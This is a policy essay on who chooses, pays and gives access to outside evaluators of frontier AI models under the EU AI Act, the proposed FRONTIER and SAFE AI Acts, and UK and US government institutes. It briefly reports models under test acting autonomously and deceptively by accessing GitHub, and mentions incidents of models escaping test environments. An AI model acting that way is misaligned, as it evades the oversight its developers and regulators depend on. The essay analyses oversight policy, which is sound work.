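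The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, gave the AI Office a more active part. It called for independent expert testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators", as quoted by the news site The Decoder. The AI Office was only an example, so the draft might have let a company use a private evaluator instead, but it would have made testing by the regulator a normal way to meet the duty. In the final Appendix 3.5, the AI Office appears only as a source of help for smaller companies, and its main job is now to read about tests done by others.

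### From public call to model report: an invented case

Suppose Halden, an imaginary Signatory, wants to release a model called H-3 in 65 business days, or 13 weeks. Halden has to deal with the four specified risks.

Manipulation is the easiest risk to handle, because H-3 seems no more persuasive than H-2, which went through the full assessment last year. Halden runs the quick benchmarks, finds no relevant change and claims the exemption for similarly safe models. For loss of control, it hires an evaluator it has used before. It doesn't need a public call, because the Code mentions the call only as one way to show that a company searched for evaluators. Halden has no suitable partner for the weapons and cyberattack tests, so it opens a call on day 1 and closes it on day 20.

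Two qualified groups apply for the cyberattack tests. One wants access to activations and 30 business days. The other will accept 20 business days with the helpful-only version and its chains of thought. Halden picks the second group and pays it a fee equal to 5% of the group's annual income, so the group is probably independent. Only one group applies for the weapons tests, and it lacks proper information-security protocols. Halden turns it down and so has failed to appoint an evaluator for that risk.

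Contracts and security checks take until day 30. The tests run from day 31 to day 50, and Halden keeps no record of the prompts because the evaluators refuse permission. The evaluators find that H-3 can break into a kind of company network that it failed to break into in Halden's own tests. Halden strengthens its safeguards and tests them again. It has only its own results for weapons, so it uses a wider safety margin there. It decides that all the risks are acceptable and releases H-3 on day 65.

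The Model Report is due by release, but the AI Office does not have to approve it first. The report can also come up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes Halden is acting in good faith. In that case, Halden must promptly send an interim report explaining why it went ahead and how the outsiders' findings affected the decision. The interim report need not explain why Halden chose this cyberattack group or why nobody outside the company tested H-3 for weapons risks, so those explanations could arrive on day 80, three weeks after customers began using the model.

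Halden has followed the Code at every step, assuming the access it gave evaluators was adequate. The group that asked for activations had no access to H-3 before release, and the report may not mention that group. The group can apply for free access under Measure 3.5 once the model is on the market, but customers will already be exposed to any danger it finds.

### When the Commission does the testing

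Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission bypass the company's choice. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, a law firm's copy of the provision, sets out two grounds. After consulting the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance with the Act if the documents and information it has requested are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The AI Office could therefore have tested H-3 for weapons risks even if Halden had provided sufficient documents and information.

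The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work, and the provider must give access. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions APIs and "other technical means", including source code, but a company could dispute how much access that general language requires. The Commission therefore drafted a more detailed implementing regulation. CMS, another law firm, noted that the draft already covered APIs, source code, weights and the computers that host the model. Uuk (2026) welcomed the initiative on behalf of the Future of Life Institute that April, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*.

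The Commission adopted the final text on 20 July 2026, and it took effect on 10 August. The text kept all four kinds of access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also allows the Commission to inspect and change the state of the system during a test, and to demand "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission must specify the access it wants and set a deadline, and the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so that a company cannot comply by providing a connection too slow to use. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did.

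This goes far beyond what the Code guarantees to an evaluator hired by a developer. The Code's list includes neither weights nor hosting infrastructure, and it lets the company judge what is adequate.

The Commission can find experts through an open call, choose them from a standing list it keeps, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures. Providers can object that an expert lacks independence or competence, but they have no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert lacks either.

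The test of independence is also broader than the Code's. The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract the expert has had with the provider under evaluation "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The rule covers unpaid access agreements as well as paid ones and, unlike the Code's definition, addresses dependence on the industry as a whole.

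| Decision | Testing under the Code, before release | Evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Evaluators who meet the Code's tests, as the company judges them | AI Office staff, or experts the Commission considers independent and qualified |
| Who is picked | Company | Commission |
| Depth of access | Company, to an "adequate" standard | Commission, up to weights and employee-level access |
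| Methods | Evaluator, within the agreed scope | Commission and its experts |
| Who pays | Not specified; often the company | Commission |
| Who sees the results | Company and AI Office; publication depends partly on the contract | Commission, under confidentiality rules |

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The implementing regulation also lets it keep a model off the market temporarily before formal proceedings begin, if the matter is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach.

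The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

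In September, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesperson, asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, had said the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, added that the AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

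If the answers to a formal request are also insufficient, the AI Office has grounds for an evaluation under Article 92. It does not appear to have announced one by early December 2026.

After the incidents, Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Code has a similar gap. It requires a full assessment, with outside evaluators, at least before a model goes on the market, but earlier in development a Signatory can use lighter tests that need not follow Appendices 3.4 and 3.5. A company could therefore follow the rules on outside testing and still have no outsider examining a model when it escapes. The AI Office may be trying to close the gap, since the European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders work inside the company.

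Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. In 2025, the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement was about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Virkkunen promised a call to expand the EU's evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, aiming to have it operating by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Until then, a deep evaluation of a frontier model would probably require outside experts, and many of the best qualified will have had a contract with a developer in the previous 12 months.

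## Regulators that license or assign evaluators

A government can license evaluators, which means deciding who may evaluate AI companies, and it can also assign them to particular companies. It can do the first without the second, just as governments license doctors without choosing each patient's doctor. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act provides for a form of assignment, whereas American proposals rely mostly on licensing.

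Licensing can keep incompetent evaluators out of the market, but a developer can still hire the most agreeable of those that remain. A regulator can prevent this by assigning evaluators itself, though it then has to know which evaluator suits which model, and developers have much of that knowledge.

### The case for licensed competitors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the best-known argument for licensing in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They propose that governments set outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would devise their own rules and tests and compete for customers. The government would check whether the companies under each regulator were achieving the outcomes, and could withdraw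 the regulator's licence if they were not.

Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and they take years to revise technical rules. A private regulator could pay market salaries and change a test within weeks. Competition would also reward a regulator for inventing a cheaper or less intrusive test, as long as the test still worked.

A government that relies on private regulators must be able to tell whether they work. Aviation regulators can count crashes, but catastrophes caused by AI are too rare for a private regulator's record to show whether it is good or just lucky. The government would therefore have to judge the quality of the testing directly, which requires the expertise it was relying on private regulators to provide.

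Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers certified by government-authorised private bodies would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection gives them a reason to take part, and it might also make them wary of careless certifiers if they would lose it when their certifier lost its authorisation.

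The nonprofit Fathom campaigns for a competitive marketplace of independent verification organizations (IVOs). It opposes fixed rules because, its chief executive Andrew Freedman argues, AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, makes much the same case for licensing verifiers instead of putting detailed technical standards into law.

These are good arguments against detailed legislation, but weaker ones for letting the developer choose among the licensed bodies, because competition improves a product only in the ways its buyer cares about. A developer worried about safety may want the most thorough verifier, but one with a launch date and a nervous board may want a quick and discreet one.

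### The FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would write the idea into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists further sponsors from both parties and shows that the bill went to committee. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that their earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, also provided for IVOs. In a reaction carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" but still wanted some improvements.

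The bill would create two outside checks. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor every year to determine whether it has followed its own safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The IVO's job is more important, because a company could pass the audit by following a bad framework.

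The developer's precautions are "good enough" if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that it will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Suppose two verifiers agree that a model will bring benefits worth $40 billion and that the worst plausible accident would do $1 trillion in harm. If one puts the chance of the accident at 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes, but if the other puts it at 5%, the expected harm is $50 billion and the model fails. Both estimates might be defensible, and the developer would have chosen the verifier.

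#### Applicants propose their own methods

An organisation applying for a licence submits a plan to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan sets out its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe and check corrective action, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find every element adequate before granting the licence. The bill also calls for minimum requirements for assessments, which would give applicants a starting point.

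This arrangement suits a young science, because nobody yet knows which tests are best and the verifiers could try different ones. But Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that when every firm invents its own approach "it's really hard to compare numbers across firms". Developers could also choose verifiers whose methods favour their models. A company whose model behaves well in short tests but badly in long ones could hire a verifier that specialises in short tests, and both would be obeying the law.

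#### Independence from the industry

The Under Secretary must find that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This wording, unlike the EU Code's definition, covers dependence on the industry as a whole.

Read literally, though, the provision would apply to every successful IVO. A new IVO might have no income from the industry when it applies, but very large developers would soon be paying for its work, and its licence can be revoked if a change compromises its independence. The sponsors presumably did not intend an IVO to lose its licence for winning customers. The bill requires regulations on conflicts of interest but leaves the Under Secretary to decide how much income from developers is too much, and whether to treat assessment fees differently from consulting fees or investments.

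The rules for the yearly compliance auditor are more precise. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The IVO section has no matching ban, though the Under Secretary could add one.

#### The developer retains the verifier

The company chooses its own IVO. It must choose within a year of the first licence going to an IVO that has capacity to take on a client, or within 90 days of becoming a very large developer, whichever is later. If no organisation met the independence test, the duty would never begin, which puts some pressure on the Under Secretary to read the test generously.

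The bill lets a developer freely replace its verifier without explaining why. American public companies, by contrast, must disclose when they change their financial auditor and whether they had disagreed with the previous one. A similar rule for IVOs would add little burden and at least make evaluator shopping visible.

#### Access on request

The developer must give an IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and whatever else is "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The developer may impose only security measures that are reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer that refuses access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

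Under the Code, the company judges what access is adequate. The bill is stronger in this respect because the verifier requests access and the developer has to justify a refusal. But the bill does not mention activations, helpful-only models or a minimum testing period, so a developer could still argue that a particular kind of access is unnecessary. There is no arbitrator to settle the dispute quickly. The Attorney General could go to court, but probably long after the assessment was due.

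The verifier must therefore describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. For example, a reader would learn that the company had refused access to the model's activations, and would not mistake a shallow test for a deep one. This disclosure works best when the verifier is willing to complain about its client.

#### Reports to both sides at once

The verifier decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months, and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't hold back an unwelcome report or bargain over the final text before the regulator receives it, though it could still discuss a draft with the verifier beforehand.

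The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will correct any problems. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those plans are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary and that opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the verifier believes a catastrophe is imminent, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

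None of these dates depends on when a model is released. A developer could launch a model in March, between reports in January and July, and the verifier might not examine it until customers had been using it for months. The verifier can report more often, and must report within seven days if it concludes that new capabilities have made its earlier findings out of date. The EU Code is stricter on timing because it requires outside testing before release, with some exemptions.

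#### A power close to assignment

The Under Secretary may also, at any time, order a developer to obtain an extra assessment, or order "a licensed IVO" to prepare one, to reproduce earlier findings, check that the company has fixed a problem or respond to a change in risk. The wording does not limit the second kind of order to the verifier the developer hired, so the Under Secretary could apparently send a different one. The developer's duty to give access likewise covers "an IVO", not only the one it hired.

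A regulator that used this clause regularly would have a modest system of assignment. The developer would choose its usual verifier, knowing that another might repeat the work. The bill doesn't specify who would pay the second verifier or whether that verifier could decline the job. Either gap could make the power hard to use.

The regulator would also need staff who can judge competing methods. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, argues that the bill does little to establish the office that would carry it out. The bill creates the Under Secretary's position in its list of definitions, and the registration fee that developers pay covers the cost of running the register but not the cost of licensing verifiers.

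### The revised bill, its rival and the states

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The largest change concerns the states. The July bill would have stopped them from imposing new duties on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind the bill was meant to address. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Under the revised version, a state that distrusted the developers' choice of verifier could try to assign one itself, which the July bill would probably have prevented.

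The revision still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, also uses IVOs but requires government approval before a developer can release an advanced model. An official has to decide whether the verifier's evidence justifies a release, regardless of who picked the verifier, and a report with too little evidence might delay it. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to hire a verifier whose work the government trusts. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would use government evaluators instead.

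Illinois has gone furthest among the states. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The developer must obtain the audit, so it probably chooses the auditor. California's SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO at all. So the state laws also don't assign evaluators to developers.

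### A licensed verifier still needs customers

Perhaps six or so companies would count as very large developers. If there were six of equal size, even a licensed verifier that lost one as a client would lose a sixth of the market, and the other five would notice why. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and "truly independent verification".

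Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which sells assurance, told Fathom that a "pay-for-play business" will always raise doubts about impartiality, so accreditors must oversee auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said it is currently "nearly impossible" to be a purely independent evaluator. Fathom concedes that AI assurance has no shared definition of independence or conflict of interest.

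The FRONTIER Act makes the Under Secretary the accreditor, and its main answer to the objection is the threat of losing a licence. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the verifier shows that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act. This gives verifiers a self-interested reason to report problems in writing.

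Revocation answers the objection only if someone checks verifiers' work often enough to trigger it, because mistakes may otherwise take a long time to surface. If a lenient verifier overlooks a flaw with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of five years without one is 0.99^5, or about 95%. The verifier would be weighing a small risk of losing its licence against the much more immediate risk of losing a client. If the Under Secretary ordered a second verifier to repeat one assessment in four, the lenient verifier would face a real prospect of exposure every year.

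Funding disclosure is a weaker safeguard. The regulations must require IVOs to report their sources of funding and how they generate revenue, and to examine the independence of their own staff and leaders. The Under Secretary could then spot an IVO that earned, say, 70% of its income from one developer. But every IVO in the market would earn money from developers, and disclosure doesn't remove the incentive that creates.

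The third safeguard is a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO would count the licensed IVOs, look for barriers to new entrants, assess how independent the verifiers are and recommend changes. It is useful that the GAO is outside the Commerce Department, because the Under Secretary might be slow to admit having licensed the wrong organisations. But the GAO could not overrule a verifier or reopen an assessment, and its first report would be due a year after the bill became law, possibly before developers had to hire a verifier.

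Another clause in the bill weakens licensed IVOs' incentives by protecting them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception covers deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence. For example, the owners of a power grid that suffered $2 billion in damage could not sue the IVO, however careless it had been.

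This protection from lawsuits has a decent rationale. Fathom warns that unlimited liability keeps evaluators out of the field, and a small research group could not survive a single very large claim. But if injured people can't sue a verifier, it has mainly the regulator and its own reputation as reasons to resist its client's wishes. A cap on damages would have kept some of the legal pressure on verifiers.

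### How UK financial regulators appoint a reviewer

British financial regulation already uses a form of assignment. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority can order a bank, insurer or other regulated firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm with expertise in the regulator's area of concern.

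The regulator first writes down its concern and the scope of the review. It may then let the firm hire the reviewer, but only one that the regulator has nominated or approved. Since 2013, it has also been able to appoint the reviewer itself, normally from a panel of organisations it has already screened. The firm pays in either case. If the firm hires the reviewer, the contract must allow the reviewer to speak directly to the regulator. The reviewer reports its findings, and the regulator decides what to do about them.

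The bank pays for the review but may not choose the reviewer, so it can't promise a lenient reviewer next year's work. The reviewer might still hope to sell the bank consulting services later, so the regulator has to check for other business between them.

Under this approach, if an AI regulator doubted a developer's claim that its safeguards stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, it might order a review, appoint a team of specialist hackers and charge the developer for the work. The developer could point out a conflict of interest or a security problem, but couldn't propose a more sympathetic team.

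Parliament has already extended the idea to some AI products. Section 104 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, appoint a skilled person to examine an online service at the provider's expense. The Act covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web or let users share what they generate. But it is meant to protect users from illegal and harmful content, and it gives Ofcom no general power to have outsiders test unreleased frontier models. Among proposals for frontier AI, Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory fund is closest to the skilled person model.

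AI lacks several things that make skilled person reviews work in finance. Financial regulators can draw on large professions whose members already know how to review a bank, whereas a panel of frontier AI evaluators might have only about a dozen members, some with current contracts with the developer. Financial reviewers can also check a firm against detailed rules, but AI evaluators would often have to invent a test and then defend it to a company that knows the model better than they do.

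Timing is another difficulty. A review of how a bank sold pensions can take several months because the sales have already happened, but an AI developer might plan to launch a finished model next month. An AI regulator would need contracts, security clearances and evaluators ready in advance, or the power to delay the launch. Financial regulators also have unusual leverage because banks need their permission to operate, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would only require AI developers to register.

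### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act also takes the choice of outside researchers away from the company. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want a platform's internal data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content apply to a national authority called the Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established, which is Ireland for many of the largest platforms, makes the final decision.

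Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research. They must also show that they can keep the data secure, need it for their project and will publish their results free of charge. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request, and the platform must provide the data.

The platform can ask the coordinator to amend the request within 15 days, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that providing access would create serious risks to security or confidential information. It must also propose another way to meet the researchers' needs, and the coordinator then decides. The detailed rules for this system took effect in October 2025, so it has a short record.

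The researchers apply with their own questions rather than being assigned, and a public authority decides whether to admit them. This can bring in people that neither the company nor the regulator would have thought of. But it leaves gaps wherever no researcher applies, and academics who need to publish something new may not want to do a routine check of a company's monitoring system.

| Decision | July FRONTIER Act, regular assessment | UK skilled person, appointed directly | Digital Services Act, Article 40 |
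|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Organisations the Under Secretary licenses | Usually members of the regulator's panel | Researchers the coordinator approves |
| Who picks | Developer | Regulator | Researchers apply; coordinator approves |
| What they examine | Framework and safeguards, using the verifier's approved methods | Whatever the regulator specifies | The researchers' own question, within the law's purposes |
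| Who decides access | Verifier requests; developer must provide what is reasonably necessary | Regulator sets the scope; firm must cooperate | Coordinator, after any objection from the platform |
| Who pays the evaluator | Developer | Firm | Researchers' funders |
| Who sees the results | Regulator and developer; redacted version for the public | Regulator and usually the firm | Everyone |

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers would let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide which researchers deserve protected access. As under Article 40, the vetting would be independent, but developers would take part voluntarily. Under the EU Code, developers promise independent evaluators free access after release, but they assess the applications themselves.

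The rule on objections would also work well for AI evaluations. A developer that refused to share activations would have to offer an alternative, such as letting the evaluator run its analysis on the company's own computers, and a public authority would decide whether that was enough. Kalkar and colleagues' arbitration authority would have a similar role. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an evaluator can describe the refusal in its report or refer it for enforcement, but neither step would get it the activations in time for the test.

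Other parts would fit frontier AI testing badly. Platforms mostly hand over records of past events, and a researcher can analyse a copy for months. An evaluator of a frontier model needs to interact with it before its release, sometimes in a version with few safeguards. Nearly everything of interest inside an unreleased model is also a trade secret, so developers could object to almost every request. Finally, the rule that independence means freedom from commercial interests would exclude both Accenture and small specialist companies that have some of the best testers. Losing Accenture may be tolerable, but losing the specialists may not be.

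The duty to publish would need the most rewriting. A researcher who finds that a platform recommends illegal goods can usually publish how it does so. But an evaluator who finds a sequence of prompts that gets a model to help culture a pathogen should give it to the developer and the regulator, and publish only what others need to know about the risk.

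## Government institutes that test models themselves

A regulator that licenses or assigns evaluators still relies on other organisations to do the testing. Britain and the United States have also hired their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department. Both started as "AI Safety Institutes" in 2023, and their governments removed "safety" from their names in 2025. They are not regulators and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model.

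### What a government tester can offer

Taxpayers fund the institutes, so they don't lose a paying client when they write a harsh report. METR takes no fees from developers either, but it depends on donors. A government can also pay for slow preparation that no single client would commission. The UK institute spent five months building one simulated company network before it tested any model on it.

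Governments also know things that private evaluators do not. To judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is dangerous, a tester has to know whether it is correct, and the correct answer may be classified. In cybersecurity, the UK institute can consult the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps British organisations respond to serious attacks. A private firm could build an equally difficult test, but would have more trouble finding out whether the test resembled what hostile states are doing.

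A government institute can also compare models from different companies. In April 2026 the UK institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks of this kind. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one model family, which neither company could have established by testing only its own model.

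The institute also runs the same tests on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The Decoder reported that on one test, The Last Ones, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's older Opus 4.5, and open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months. A government could use that figure to estimate how long it has before a new hacking ability becomes available to anyone with enough computing power.

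Evaluators outside government can also study models across companies, as METR did in early 2026 with the internal models of four developers. But METR could do this only because all four agreed to take part in the same exercise, whereas a government could make participation compulsory.

The case for secure government facilities is less clear. Governments have vetted staff and experience protecting secrets, but a test can still go wrong. The AI Security Institute disclosed an incident in which models under test acted autonomously and deceptively in the real world, accessing the software platform GitHub. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so they had not escaped. It notified GitHub before publishing its account. In a separate exercise, the institute had AI models search a staging copy of its own research platform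 for configuration errors, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. The institute deserves credit for looking for these problems and publishing them, but a developer can still reasonably ask how a government laboratory will protect an unreleased model.

### How the two institutes get access

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle that governments could test their models before release. The UK institute has since relied on cooperation with individual companies, and no British law requires a developer to take part. Outsiders know more about the tests than about the terms under which they take place.

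The US centre, CAISI, works through voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 CAISI announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies (Roll Call, 2026).

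It is unclear how voluntary the American system still is. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, a company that declines a review might struggle to release its model on schedule, even though no statute requires the review.

The institutes can get versions of a model that are not available to customers. The UK institute, for example, has used models with the developer's safeguards turned off for its cyber tests. These tests help it measure the most a model can do, but it learns little from them about what an ordinary user could achieve. It tests safeguards separately, and its published work on GPT-5.5 covered both safeguards and the model's hacking skill.

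The UK institute publishes many of its cyber results in some detail. CAISI publishes more selectively. In one of its best-known reports, from September 2025, it examined models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI needed no agreement with the company because anyone could download the models' weights. In late 2024, the British and American institutes published joint tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.

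The UK institute built its hardest network with SpecterOps, a private security company, so in that case the government chose the outside experts and decided what they should do. The government does not decide whom developers hire for their own tests. For example, OpenAI worked separately with Irregular, a private evaluator, to test the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

### The December 2026 test of OpenAI's models

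On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. The test uses a "range", a simulated network in which a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone. The range, called Zero Energy, represents a company that follows many recommended practices for defending a network. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weakness planted for the model to find. The NCSC reviewed its design.

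The institute wanted to know whether a model could find its way through such a network without human help. It tested three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled. Its work on GPT-6.2 Astra began on 10 November and lasted four days, before OpenAI had launched the model. Constantin (2026) gives the main results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

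| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models went beyond reusing known tools and did original security research, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

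Twelve successes in 12 runs do not prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate were 78%, it would still succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be explained by chance.

The institute said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of the second ability, though the target was a simulation.

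Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's defenders might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack and shut it out. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report, also warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public use.

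The institute needed only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, far fewer than the EU Code of Practice suggests, because it had the range ready before it received the model. Permanent testers have an advantage because an evaluator hired for one release may spend most of its access period building and fixing the test.

The access was deep only because the model's safeguards were off. An evaluator can run a test like this through ordinary queries, without access to the model's activations or weights. The test also covered only one danger, and was not designed to find out whether the model would deceive its developer or help someone make a biological weapon.

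OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the institute published. The company disclosed its "Critical" rating at launch, so the delay probably misled nobody, but it might have mattered a lot if the institute had disagreed with the rating.

### Government evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can follow training, read internal records and question staff before the company sets a launch date. The evaluator may also learn of models the company uses only internally. So far, these evaluators have come mainly from private groups such as METR, at the companies' invitation.

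A proposed American law would have government evaluators test AI models. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026. A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that "No industry gets to police itself", and Maloy says the bill brings in outsiders to check the companies' work.

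As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators inside each company would test models before the company used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a specified level of human oversight.

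The government would therefore choose the evaluators, and the companies would have no say in the choice. The regulator would presumably decide how much access evaluators get, within the limits of the final law. The sponsors promise companies due process, so a developer would probably have some way to challenge an excessive demand.

The draft has a serious timing problem because the commerce secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the evaluators might not start work until December 2028. Until then, the secretary would have to rely on tests that companies had agreed to.

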